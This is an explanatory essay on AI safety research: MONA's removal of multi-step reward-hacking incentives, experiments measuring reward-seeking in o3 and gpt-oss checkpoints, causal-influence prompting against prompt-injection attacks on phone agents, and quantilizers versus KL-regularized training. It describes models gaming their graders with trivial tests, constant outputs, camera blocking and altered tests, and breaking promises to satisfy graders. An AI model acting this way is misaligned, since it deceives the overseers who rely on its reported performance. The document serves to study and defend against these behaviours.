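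Stability is hard to establish in advance. One bad outcome from ordinary behavior shows that a state is unstable, but no comparable demonstration exists for stability. Farquhar and colleagues call it contingent, empirical and a matter of degree, and note that the earlier proposals they recast all depend on it without saying so. Stability seems most plausible for something that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. They also suggest that political preferences may be stable, because these already withstand competing attempts at persuasion. The case for the stability of tastes on a recommendation site is weaker, at least if real users resemble the simulated ones, whose preferences drifted even when the articles were random.

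## Checking a designed incentive in trained models

Deleting a path from a diagram changes what training rewards, but researchers still have to check how the trained system behaves. Few people have trained anything on a path-specific objective, so there is little evidence about how such systems behave. There is more evidence on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a causal influence diagram to prove which incentives the method removes, then trained language models and simple simulated agents with it to see whether the unwanted behavior went away.

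### An objective that stops at the next step

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. MONA targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might write very easy tests for its own program and then write a poor program that passes them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits an action with everything that follows. In state s_i, an optimal agent picks the action a_i that maximizes

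r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

where the sum runs over all later steps j, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and adds a second reward for the current step:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the episode turns out. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose benefit the overseer can foresee.

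The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares the two objectives at the moment the agent takes action a_i. The ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from then to the end of the episode. The MONA agent has one on the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path test from *Agent Incentives*. In ordinary training, the diagram has a path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j to each later reward, where s_i is the state just after the action. Under MONA, the later rewards still exist, but they aren't utility nodes and have no arrows leading to one, so the agent gains nothing by controlling them.

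The theorem's result for MONA is stronger than its result for ordinary agents, because a missing path rules out the incentive in every system that fits the graph. The claim that an ordinary agent has an incentive on every later state goes slightly further than the proof, which shows only that it may have one. This doesn't matter much for certifying the design, which relies only on the missing paths.

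Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA also doesn't require designers to have a causal model or estimate what would have happened under a default action, because it removes the path by leaving later rewards out of the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

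The certificate holds only if the training matches the diagram, and a mismatch is most likely in the approval. In the safest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, they let the episode run and base their approval on the total reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In another of the paper's environments, on loan applications, the researchers had a frozen model finish each episode and used its score as the approval. This restored a path from the action through later events to the approval, and multi-step hacking returned.

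The mismatch could also arise outside the training code. If developers trained twenty models with MONA and released the one with the highest total reward, they would select for the long-range success that the objective leaves out, much as the video site did with its monthly contest.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The main language-model experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps. In the first, the model received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests. A frozen language model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. Because Gemini already solved such problems well, the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve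 it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same reward functions and differed only in whether the reward for the program could influence how the model learned to write tests. Across ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training reached higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests the model had never seen.

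In the transcripts, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Returning the input instead saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

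An earlier sign of trouble appeared at 300 to 400 steps, when both agents were still writing mostly reasonable code. One problem asked for a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences in its tests.

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that models tried multi-step hacks during both kinds of training, so MONA didn't succeed just because the hacks never came up. But MONA's reward for tests didn't favor thorough ones, so an agent that wrote the same correct test ten times would have lost nothing at that step. The better tests presumably came from habits Gemini already had, which MONA gave it no reason to abandon. A model that started with worse habits might have kept them too.

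The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid, usually four squares by four. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

The approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, and the researchers added random noise to imitate less reliable overseers. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. MONA agents, which look only one step ahead, didn't learn to block the camera. Agents that looked further ahead hacked more often. With noisier approval, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

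Without approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to do the job, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. In this environment, then, approval mostly helps agents do the job, while safety comes mostly from the short horizon. When the researchers made the camera harder to block by requiring two or three boxes, agents could safely plan further ahead. A real designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a conservatively short horizon.

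The most direct check started from an agent that always hacked. Because the agent had already found the hack, MONA could succeed only by changing what training reinforced. The agent stopped hacking and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

Approval in Camera Dropbox came from an overseer that knew the right answer, which real overseers often don't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this with approval learned from data. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

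| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

"Oracle" approval is the perfect approval used in the original experiment. Heath took the figures for oracle approval and ordinary training from the MONA team's released results and didn't retrain those agents, so these figures confirm what the team's data contain but aren't an independent replication. The new evidence comes from the run with learned approval, where the agent neither hacked nor did the job in about 88% of episodes.

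The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety in an agent this incompetent. Blocking the camera and scoring twice is harder than scoring once, so an agent that rarely scores once will rarely manage the hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior. Most configurations also ran with only one random seed. The original paper's test with an agent that always hacks would be more informative. If learned approval reduced hacking and increased intended behavior, incompetence couldn't explain the result.

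### Incentives that remain and habits that were already there

Farquhar and colleagues don't promise that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks. They say the method "just removes the incentive from RL [reinforcement learning] to do so". This applies only to later states and rewards.

MONA leaves the incentive for single-step hacks in place. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. MONA does nothing to discourage this hack because it happens entirely within the second step. The length penalty helps, since 300 characters of special cases would lower the reward by 0.6 points, but someone had to anticipate the need for it. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This is sensible engineering advice,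 though no theorem supports it.

The agent also has an incentive to influence the approver, because the path from its action to the approval remains in the diagram. If the approver is a person, the agent can gain by making a poor action look promising. A more capable predictor doesn't necessarily help. A prediction market on whether an action will lead to a high reward might correctly forecast that a hack will succeed, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding why it works.

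Hacks can also arise by accident, if the action that sets one up happens to score well immediately. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent looking one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one looking two steps ahead earns −91. Because a shorter horizon can lead to a better long-term result, the researchers couldn't prove that short-sighted training rules out a whole class of long-term hacks. They think accidental discovery is much less dangerous than deliberate search.

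The largest gap is between an incentive and a disposition. An incentive is a property of an objective and the causal structure around it, while a disposition is what a trained model tends to do across different situations. A disposition can come from earlier training, from a character that developers have tried to instill, or from an accident of learning. The Camera Dropbox agent that began by hacking shows that a model can have a disposition without a matching incentive. Before its first MONA update, it hacked every time, even though the new objective gave it no incentive to do so.

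The theorem doesn't explain why the agent stopped, either. A habit can persist under an objective that gives no incentive for it. In Camera Dropbox, the approval favored the intended behavior, so training removed the habit. In the programming task, coverage didn't affect the grade, so a model that already had a habit of writing trivial tests might have kept it.

### Measuring what the model is disposed to do

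In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to measure reward-seeking directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed.

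They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals, in which the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same tasks. For a behavior f, a grader G and another party D, the basic measure is

R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

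where R is how often the copy with those beliefs does f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

The setup includes an opposing party because of a problem in early trials. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Stating that users want the opposite removes that explanation for the style.

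To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's lean toward graders, which the training hadn't fully overcome. Their explanation is plausible, but a method biased toward graders would give the same result. Comparisons between models are safer than any single score, because a constant bias would largely cancel out.

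The most important comparison here is between an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it then turns out that the coding job can't be finished without breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership differ on whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

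| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A diagram of this training would look much the same at both checkpoints, because a grader's score determined the reward throughout. The incentive to satisfy the grader was there from the start, but the model's disposition to follow it became much stronger, and analyzing the objective alone could not have shown by how much.

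The difference between the beliefs is better evidence than the absolute rates, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, possibly by making honesty more prominent. A similar pattern appeared in a second task about falsifying reports. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average lean toward the grader also grew during training, while behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

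Training that rewards cheating strengthens the disposition too. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to alter the tests used to score it. On a harmless choice between two ways of writing lists in Python, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the corresponding figures were 15 and 2. The synthetic documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way of cheating.

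The method is better at finding a disposition than at ruling one out. If the two copies behave alike, the model's beliefs about its grader may not affect its behavior, or the documents may not have changed those beliefs. The copies are also new models, so conclusions about the original assume that training on the documents changed little else. The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

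A similar experiment could check MONA more directly than counting hacks. One copy of a MONA-trained programming model could learn that the score on its finished program counts toward its reward, and another that only the grade on its tests counts. If the first copy then wrote easier tests than the second, it would be planning for a later reward that its MONA training gave it no incentive to pursue.

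### When the agent draws the diagram

In all the work described so far, researchers use the diagram and the agent never sees it. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead had language-model agents draw causal influence diagrams and consult them while acting. The model starts from the task and a list of available actions, and adds nodes and arrows one at a time. Its utility nodes are labeled "helpful" or "safety". Software checks the diagram for structural errors such as loops, and a text version goes into the agent's prompt with instructions to reason about the consequences of each action. The agent can revise the diagram after every step.

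On a benchmark of 4,050 cases involving risky code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% with the diagram, 30.8% with the benchmark's own safety prompt and 17.8% with a basic prompt. Revising the diagram matters most when the danger appears partway through a task. On a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the refusal rate on high-risk tasks was 80.0% with revision and 37.1% without it. In one of these tasks, the user tells the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft, which the original diagram couldn't have included.

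By the four questions, such a diagram is partly descriptive and partly directive. The nodes and arrows that represent the situation are descriptive, since the agent corrects them when the messages reveal a theft. The utility nodes direct the agent. Suppose the diagram has a node called "Privacy Violation", and the user asks the agent to share the latest message, which contains a verification code. If the agent shares the code anyway, the mistake is in its behavior, and deleting the node would not fix it.

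The method doesn't rely on a theorem. The agent reads the graph as text, and nobody applies the path test to it. The assumed facts about the phone need checking, whereas the prompt is meant to give the agent the assumed goals. Calling something a utility normally implies that the agent already pursues it, but GPT-4o's low refusal rate with the basic prompt suggests that the model wasn't giving safety much weight.

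Evidence also bears on different parts in different ways. The phone's screen can show that an arrow is wrong. An instruction to protect privacy can't be true or false, but benchmarks can test whether the diagram makes agents safer, and their results support that claim. They give less support to the idea that the causal structure is responsible for the improvement, since listing the risks might be enough. One could test this by keeping the nodes and shuffling the arrows.

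The diagram directs the agent, but its description of the phone may be wrong. Hahm and colleagues also tested attacks in which a message or post contains malicious instructions for the agent. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten attacks with the diagram and one of ten with a safety prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one with the diagram, and sometimes responded to the attacks by adding incorrect nodes to it. An agent with an incorrect diagram could follow it faithfully and still do harm, so an auditor would have to check the diagram against the phone as well as the agent's actions against the diagram.

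## What a quantilizer's guarantee says about regularized training

To use path-specific objectives or MONA, a designer has to judge where the danger lies, by deciding which variables are delicate or how far ahead an agent may safely plan. The designer of a quantilizer has to supply only a proxy reward and a base distribution that people already trust.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer design for powerful agents. A common method for training language models rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model, and some alignment writers call this quantilization. The comparison is useful, but a quantilizer's main guarantee comes from a cap on how much more likely any action can become relative to the base distribution, and the penalty doesn't impose that cap.

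### Taylor's design

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps them from the top down until their combined base probability reaches q. It then samples each action a above the cutoff with probability b(a)/q, where b(a) is the action's base probability, and never samples actions below the cutoff. An action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

On the video site, the editors' mix was 50% news, 40% cooking and 10% outrage, and outrage clips held viewers longest. A 0.5-quantilizer shows outrage 20% of the time and cooking 80%. A 0.25-quantilizer shows outrage 40% of the time and cooking 60%. At q = 1 the agent imitates the editors, and at q = 0.1 it shows only outrage.

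The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes quantilizing as a way to formalize "satisficing", or settling for an action that is good enough. An agent told to cure cancer might find that cancer rates fall if more people die of something else first. If the base distribution comes from what humans would do, a plan to cause those deaths is very improbable, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it however well it scores.

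An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would do well enough. This objection doesn't necessarily apply to a quantilizer, which will hardly ever hand its decisions to a maximizer if people in its position would hardly ever do so.

### The bound, and why nothing beats it

Because no action's probability exceeds b(a)/q, the density ratio is at most 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The designer need not know what it is. Multiplying each action's cost by its probability and adding up gives

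E_π[c] = Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q)·c(a) = E_b[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold regardless of how the proxy reward relates to the cost.

Taylor also proved that no other policy gets more proxy reward under the same constraint. Suppose a designer requires expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base level for every non-negative cost function. One such function is zero except on a single action a, so the constraint caps that action's probability at b(a)/q. Any action could be the costly one, so every action has such a cap. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

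The theorem settles some design questions. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%, since extreme scores are the most suspicious. The density ratio would still reach 10, so the worst case wouldn't improve, and the expected reward would fall. Skipping the top 5% makes sense only if the designer knows something about which actions are costly.

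To choose q, a designer needs to estimate how much hidden harm the base distribution already does. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden term the designer left out. If the hidden term is never positive and lowers the base distribution's performance by at most k on average, then a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. For the video site, with hidden harm measured in minutes of viewing, this bound gives the following guaranteed values.

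| Policy | Expected minutes | Guaranteed value, k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | **1.8** |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 3.6 | 3.2 | **2.6** | 1.6 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 6.0 | **4.0** | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The bold figure in each column is the best that any q can guarantee. When the editors' own choices cause little hidden harm, the site can optimize hard, but when they cause a lot, it should only copy the editors.

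### Where the bound stops helping

Taylor's bound covers one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T separate choices, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach (1/q)^T. This is harmless when costs add up across choices, because each choice's expected cost stays within its limit and the total therefore stays within the sum of those limits. It is a problem when the cost depends on the combination of choices.

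Taylor illustrated this with a program that buys or sells one share of stock every minute, where the base distribution is a coin toss. No decision can be more than twice as likely as under the base. If another computer recorded each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then ran the resulting file as software after a million minutes, the trader could spell out the code of a hostile AI while staying within that limit at every step. Coin tosses would almost never produce that file. Quantilizing whole sequences restores the bound, but the agent then has to rank and sample them. The same reasoning favors applying a language model's limit to complete replies or tasks rather than to each word.

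The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, because ten times its expected harm may be unacceptable if that harm is already large. Taylor noted that ordinary human actions might have large good and bad consequences through long chains of events, which roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer could multiply the bad consequences without keeping the good ones that offset them. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers* also observed that a model trained on human text is a doubtful stand-in for careful human behavior, because the text includes a lot of fiction.

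Carey made the problem of offsetting consequences precise. If the hidden term can also add value, up to a limit of c, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c for a 0.1-quantilizer. If there is no limit on what it can add, only imitation has any guarantee, because an average hidden loss of k could come from enormous harms mostly offset by enormous benefits. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing in between can't improve on the better of the two.

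Carey also tried the design in three simulated tasks, training agents to imitate the top-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Agents trained to maximize the proxy reward gamed it in all three and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them. The 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits the worst case, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor predictor of where quantilizing will help.

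### Quantilization by accident

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but some forum writers think the field has already built something close to one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model they started with. These writers argue that this takes a fairly safe distribution and optimizes it to a limited degree, as a quantilizer does. The developers added the penalty mostly to keep the outputs coherent, so its safety benefit was accidental.

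Quantilizers and KL-regularized training both have a parameter that moves them between imitating the base distribution and maximizing the proxy reward. Neither ever chooses an action with zero base probability, since the KL divergence would then be infinite. Both give up some reward to stay near a distribution that people have more reason to trust than the reward.

The forum writers note that developers can lose the benefit by running many stages of training and penalizing each stage only for its distance from the one before, which lets the model drift a long way in small steps. But regularized training differs from quantilization even within a single stage. Another commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* argued that the important part of Taylor's work was the optimality theorem, which concerns worst-case cost, rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. The commenter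 added that best-of-n and ideal KL-penalized training are also optimal, but by other criteria.

### Three distributions side by side

Best-of-n is the simplest of these methods to run. It draws n samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let F(a) be the base probability of drawing something that scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability of drawing something that scores strictly lower. If no two actions tie, a is the best of n draws exactly when all n score no higher than a and not all of them score lower. So, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive,

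π_n(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n

Under best-of-n sampling, the density ratio can't exceed n, because an output a can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which has probability at most n·b(a). Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore share a bound of 10 and are equally safe in this respect.

Best-of-n sampling has a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the corresponding quantilizer. When every individual reply is improbable, a reply that scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's replies has density ratio n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm over best-of-n's replies gives a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 10 this is 1.40 nats, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for a 0.1-quantilizer whose kept actions all have ratio 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example,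 if the base model tosses a fair coin and heads scores higher, the divergence of best-of-n never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

KL-penalized training has a different optimum. For a penalty weight β, the training objective is

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖b)

and the policy that maximizes it is the tilted distribution

π_β(a) = b(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one substitution. Solving the second formula for r(a) and putting the result into the objective turns it into

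β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π_β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this argument in a few lines.

The density ratio of the tilted distribution is e^(r(a)/β)/Z, so it depends on the size of the reward, not just the action's rank. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows how this affects any pair of outputs. If two images are equally likely under the base model and one has a proxy reward 10β higher, the tilted model produces that image about 22,000 times as often. If the proxy reward ranks the two images wrongly, tilting amplifies the error by the same factor.

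Applied to the video site, the three methods give these mixes:

| Policy | News | Cooking | Outrage | Expected minutes | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 3.32 | 1.90 | 0.14 |
| Tilted, β = 3 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 3.44 | 2.64 | 0.12 |

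The tilted policy earns the most minutes possible at its KL divergence, and more than best-of-2 earns at a higher one. It does this by making outrage clips more common than a cap of 2 would allow. The quantilizer earns the most minutes possible under that cap, but it moves much further from the editors' mix on average, mainly by dropping the news.

### One catastrophe under each method

With only three kinds of clip, the gap between a capped ratio and a capped average is small. It becomes large when a rare action is catastrophic and the proxy reward favors it. Suppose the base distribution takes a catastrophic action with probability 0.0001, and the proxy reward is 10 for that action and 0 for everything else.

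If an action has probability 0.0001 under the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it with probability at most 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If the action also scores highest, best-of-10 takes it whenever it appears among the ten draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 0.0009996.

Now suppose that all anyone knows about a policy is that its KL divergence is no more than the 2.30 nats that a 0.1-quantilizer could reach. To make the catastrophe as likely as possible within that budget, the policy moves probability p onto it and spreads the rest over other actions in their base proportions. The divergence is then

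p·ln(p / 0.0001) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p) / 0.9999)

At p = 0.318, the first term is 0.318 × 8.06 = 2.56 and the second is 0.682 × (−0.383) = −0.26, for a total of 2.30. So a policy can obey the KL limit and still bring about the catastrophe almost a third of the time. The first term adds only about 8 nats per unit of probability on the catastrophe, so a limit of 2.30 nats permits a large probability. Even best-of-10's lower figure of 1.40 nats would permit a probability of 0.21. Best-of-10 is safer than that because of how it samples, which its KL divergence doesn't reflect.

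The tilted distribution is what optimizing the penalized objective would produce. With β = 1, the catastrophe has weight 0.0001 × e^10 = 2.203 and everything else together has weight 0.9999, so the catastrophe's probability is 2.203 / 3.203, or 0.69.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.0001 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | at most 0.001 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.001 |
| Any policy within 2.30 nats of the base | up to 0.32 |
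| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.69 |

The tilted policy in the last row has a KL divergence of 5.71 nats from the base, which exceeds the quantilizer's limit. Raising β to about 1.18 lowers the divergence to 2.30 nats and the probability of catastrophe to 0.32, the worst case just calculated. When the proxy reward favors only the catastrophe, no policy with the same KL divergence makes the catastrophe more likely than the tilted policy does.

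A stronger penalty makes the catastrophe less likely. At β = 2 its probability is 0.015, with a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats, and at β = 4.34 it matches the quantilizer's 0.001. But choosing 4.34 requires knowing that the proxy overrates the catastrophe by 10. If the proxy overrates it by 20, the same β gives a probability of about 0.01, and at 40 it gives 0.5. The quantilizer and best-of-10 would stay at 0.001 in every case, because they use only the proxy's ranking.

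### Training as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same training differently. Without the penalty, they argue, reinforcement learning is unsuitable for a language model even if the reward is perfect, because the optimal policy would produce only the best-scoring text. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results. The tilted distribution has the form of a posterior, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r(a)/β) as the measure of fit. On this view, the penalty is part of what makes training an inference problem, rather than a correction added to reward maximization.

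On this view, developers first specify a target distribution and then approximate it, and they can fail at either step. The target doesn't have to come from an exponential. For example, a developer who wants a model never to swear can remove every text that contains a curse from the prior and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Developers can approximate such a target without training by rejecting unacceptable samples and drawing again.

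The equivalence also extends to nearly optimal policies. By the substitution used above, a policy whose objective value is ε below the best has a KL divergence of ε/β nats from the posterior. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same relation for tasks with many steps, so learning a nearly optimal policy is the same problem as learning the posterior to a given accuracy. The optimal policy can be identified with a posterior over whole courses of action when the environment is deterministic.

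Readers of a forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much this explains. One thought that a model often should converge on the single best output, and that anyone who wants variety should include it in the reward. This reader thought the penalty was useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and preventing it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another replied that human feedback may never be reliable on questions such as whether a complex answer is true, in which case staying close to existing data is an important protection. A third pointed out that a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person is taking actions in a world, where choosing well matters more than matching a distribution. One reply was that the answer depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a body of text.

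Ideal KL-penalized training is exactly a Bayesian update, but it only resembles quantilization. The Bayesian reading still offers no protection against a bad proxy, because it treats whatever the reward model outputs as evidence. In the catastrophe example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the evidence favors the catastrophe by a factor of 22,026, so correct inference gives posterior odds of 2.2 to 1 in favor of the catastrophe. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy that a language model can exploit, and that their account gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

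A quantilizer also performs a Bayesian update, conditioning the base distribution on the action being in the top fraction q. Conditioning on an event of probability q can't make any outcome more than 1/q times as likely, which is another way to derive Taylor's cap.

*soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post on limiting optimization, extends this to any reweighting of the base distribution. It defines an effective q as the average weight under the base distribution divided by the largest weight, and Taylor's cost bound holds with that q. For the tilted policy with β = 1, the average weight is 3.203 and the largest is 22,026, so the effective q is about 0.00015, and the bound allows expected cost to rise by a factor of nearly 6,900.

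### When best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution

Best-of-n has the cap, so the cap might also apply to ideal KL-penalized training if best-of-n approximated it. Results from 2025 and 2026 identify conditions under which the two methods agree.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) identifies exactly when the two distributions coincide for a single choice with continuous rewards. The rewards must have a ceiling, and the base model's probability of scoring below any given level must fall exponentially with that level's distance below the ceiling. Most draws from such a base model already score fairly near the ceiling. In the catastrophe example, by contrast, nearly every action scores 0 and one rare action scores far higher.

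They also prove a result for long outputs, assuming that each token depends only on a fixed number of recent ones and that the reward is a sum of local rewards. The KL divergence per token between the two methods goes to zero as the output gets longer. This is weaker than it may sound, because the number of samples has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token reply needs about 22,000 samples. A small divergence per token also doesn't limit how much more likely a particular reply becomes.

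*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes changing best-of-n sampling so that it chooses among the n samples at random, with weights e^(r/β), instead of always taking the best. The output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Plain best-of-n does not have this property in general. In a test case with three possible outputs, plain best-of-n fell short of the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50.

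How large n must be depends on coverage, or how much probability the base distribution gives to outputs that are likely under the tilted distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures coverage by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average density ratio under the tilted policy, minus 1. In the catastrophe example this is about 4,730, so the error bound for soft best-of-n is ln(1 + 4,730/n), which is too loose to be useful until n is in the thousands. With ten samples, soft best-of-n produces the catastrophe at most 0.1% of the time, because it can only select from the outputs it has drawn.

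The two methods agree when the base model produces high-scoring outputs reasonably often. They differ when those outputs are rare, which is unfortunately the case the quantilizer was designed for.

This also affects experiments that stand in for training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses tilting as an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, and computes it by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. This is a sensible way to study average reward. But a response with a base probability of one in a million would be missing from more than 99% of samples of that size, so the calculation can't show how the penalty would affect it.

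### Which guarantees carry over

The quantilizer's cost bound holds by construction for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Taylor's optimality theorem does not hold for best-of-n, because a quantilizer with the same cap earns at least as much proxy reward. Neither result holds in general for KL-penalized training, even if training reaches its ideal optimum.

The guarantee is stronger in some special cases, such as when all rewards lie within a range of width R. No density ratio in the tilted distribution can then exceed e^(R/β), so a developer can recover the factor of ten by clipping the rewards and setting β to at least R/ln 10, or about 0.43R. With this penalty, training raises the probability of the highest-reward output relative to the lowest-reward one by at most a factor of ten.

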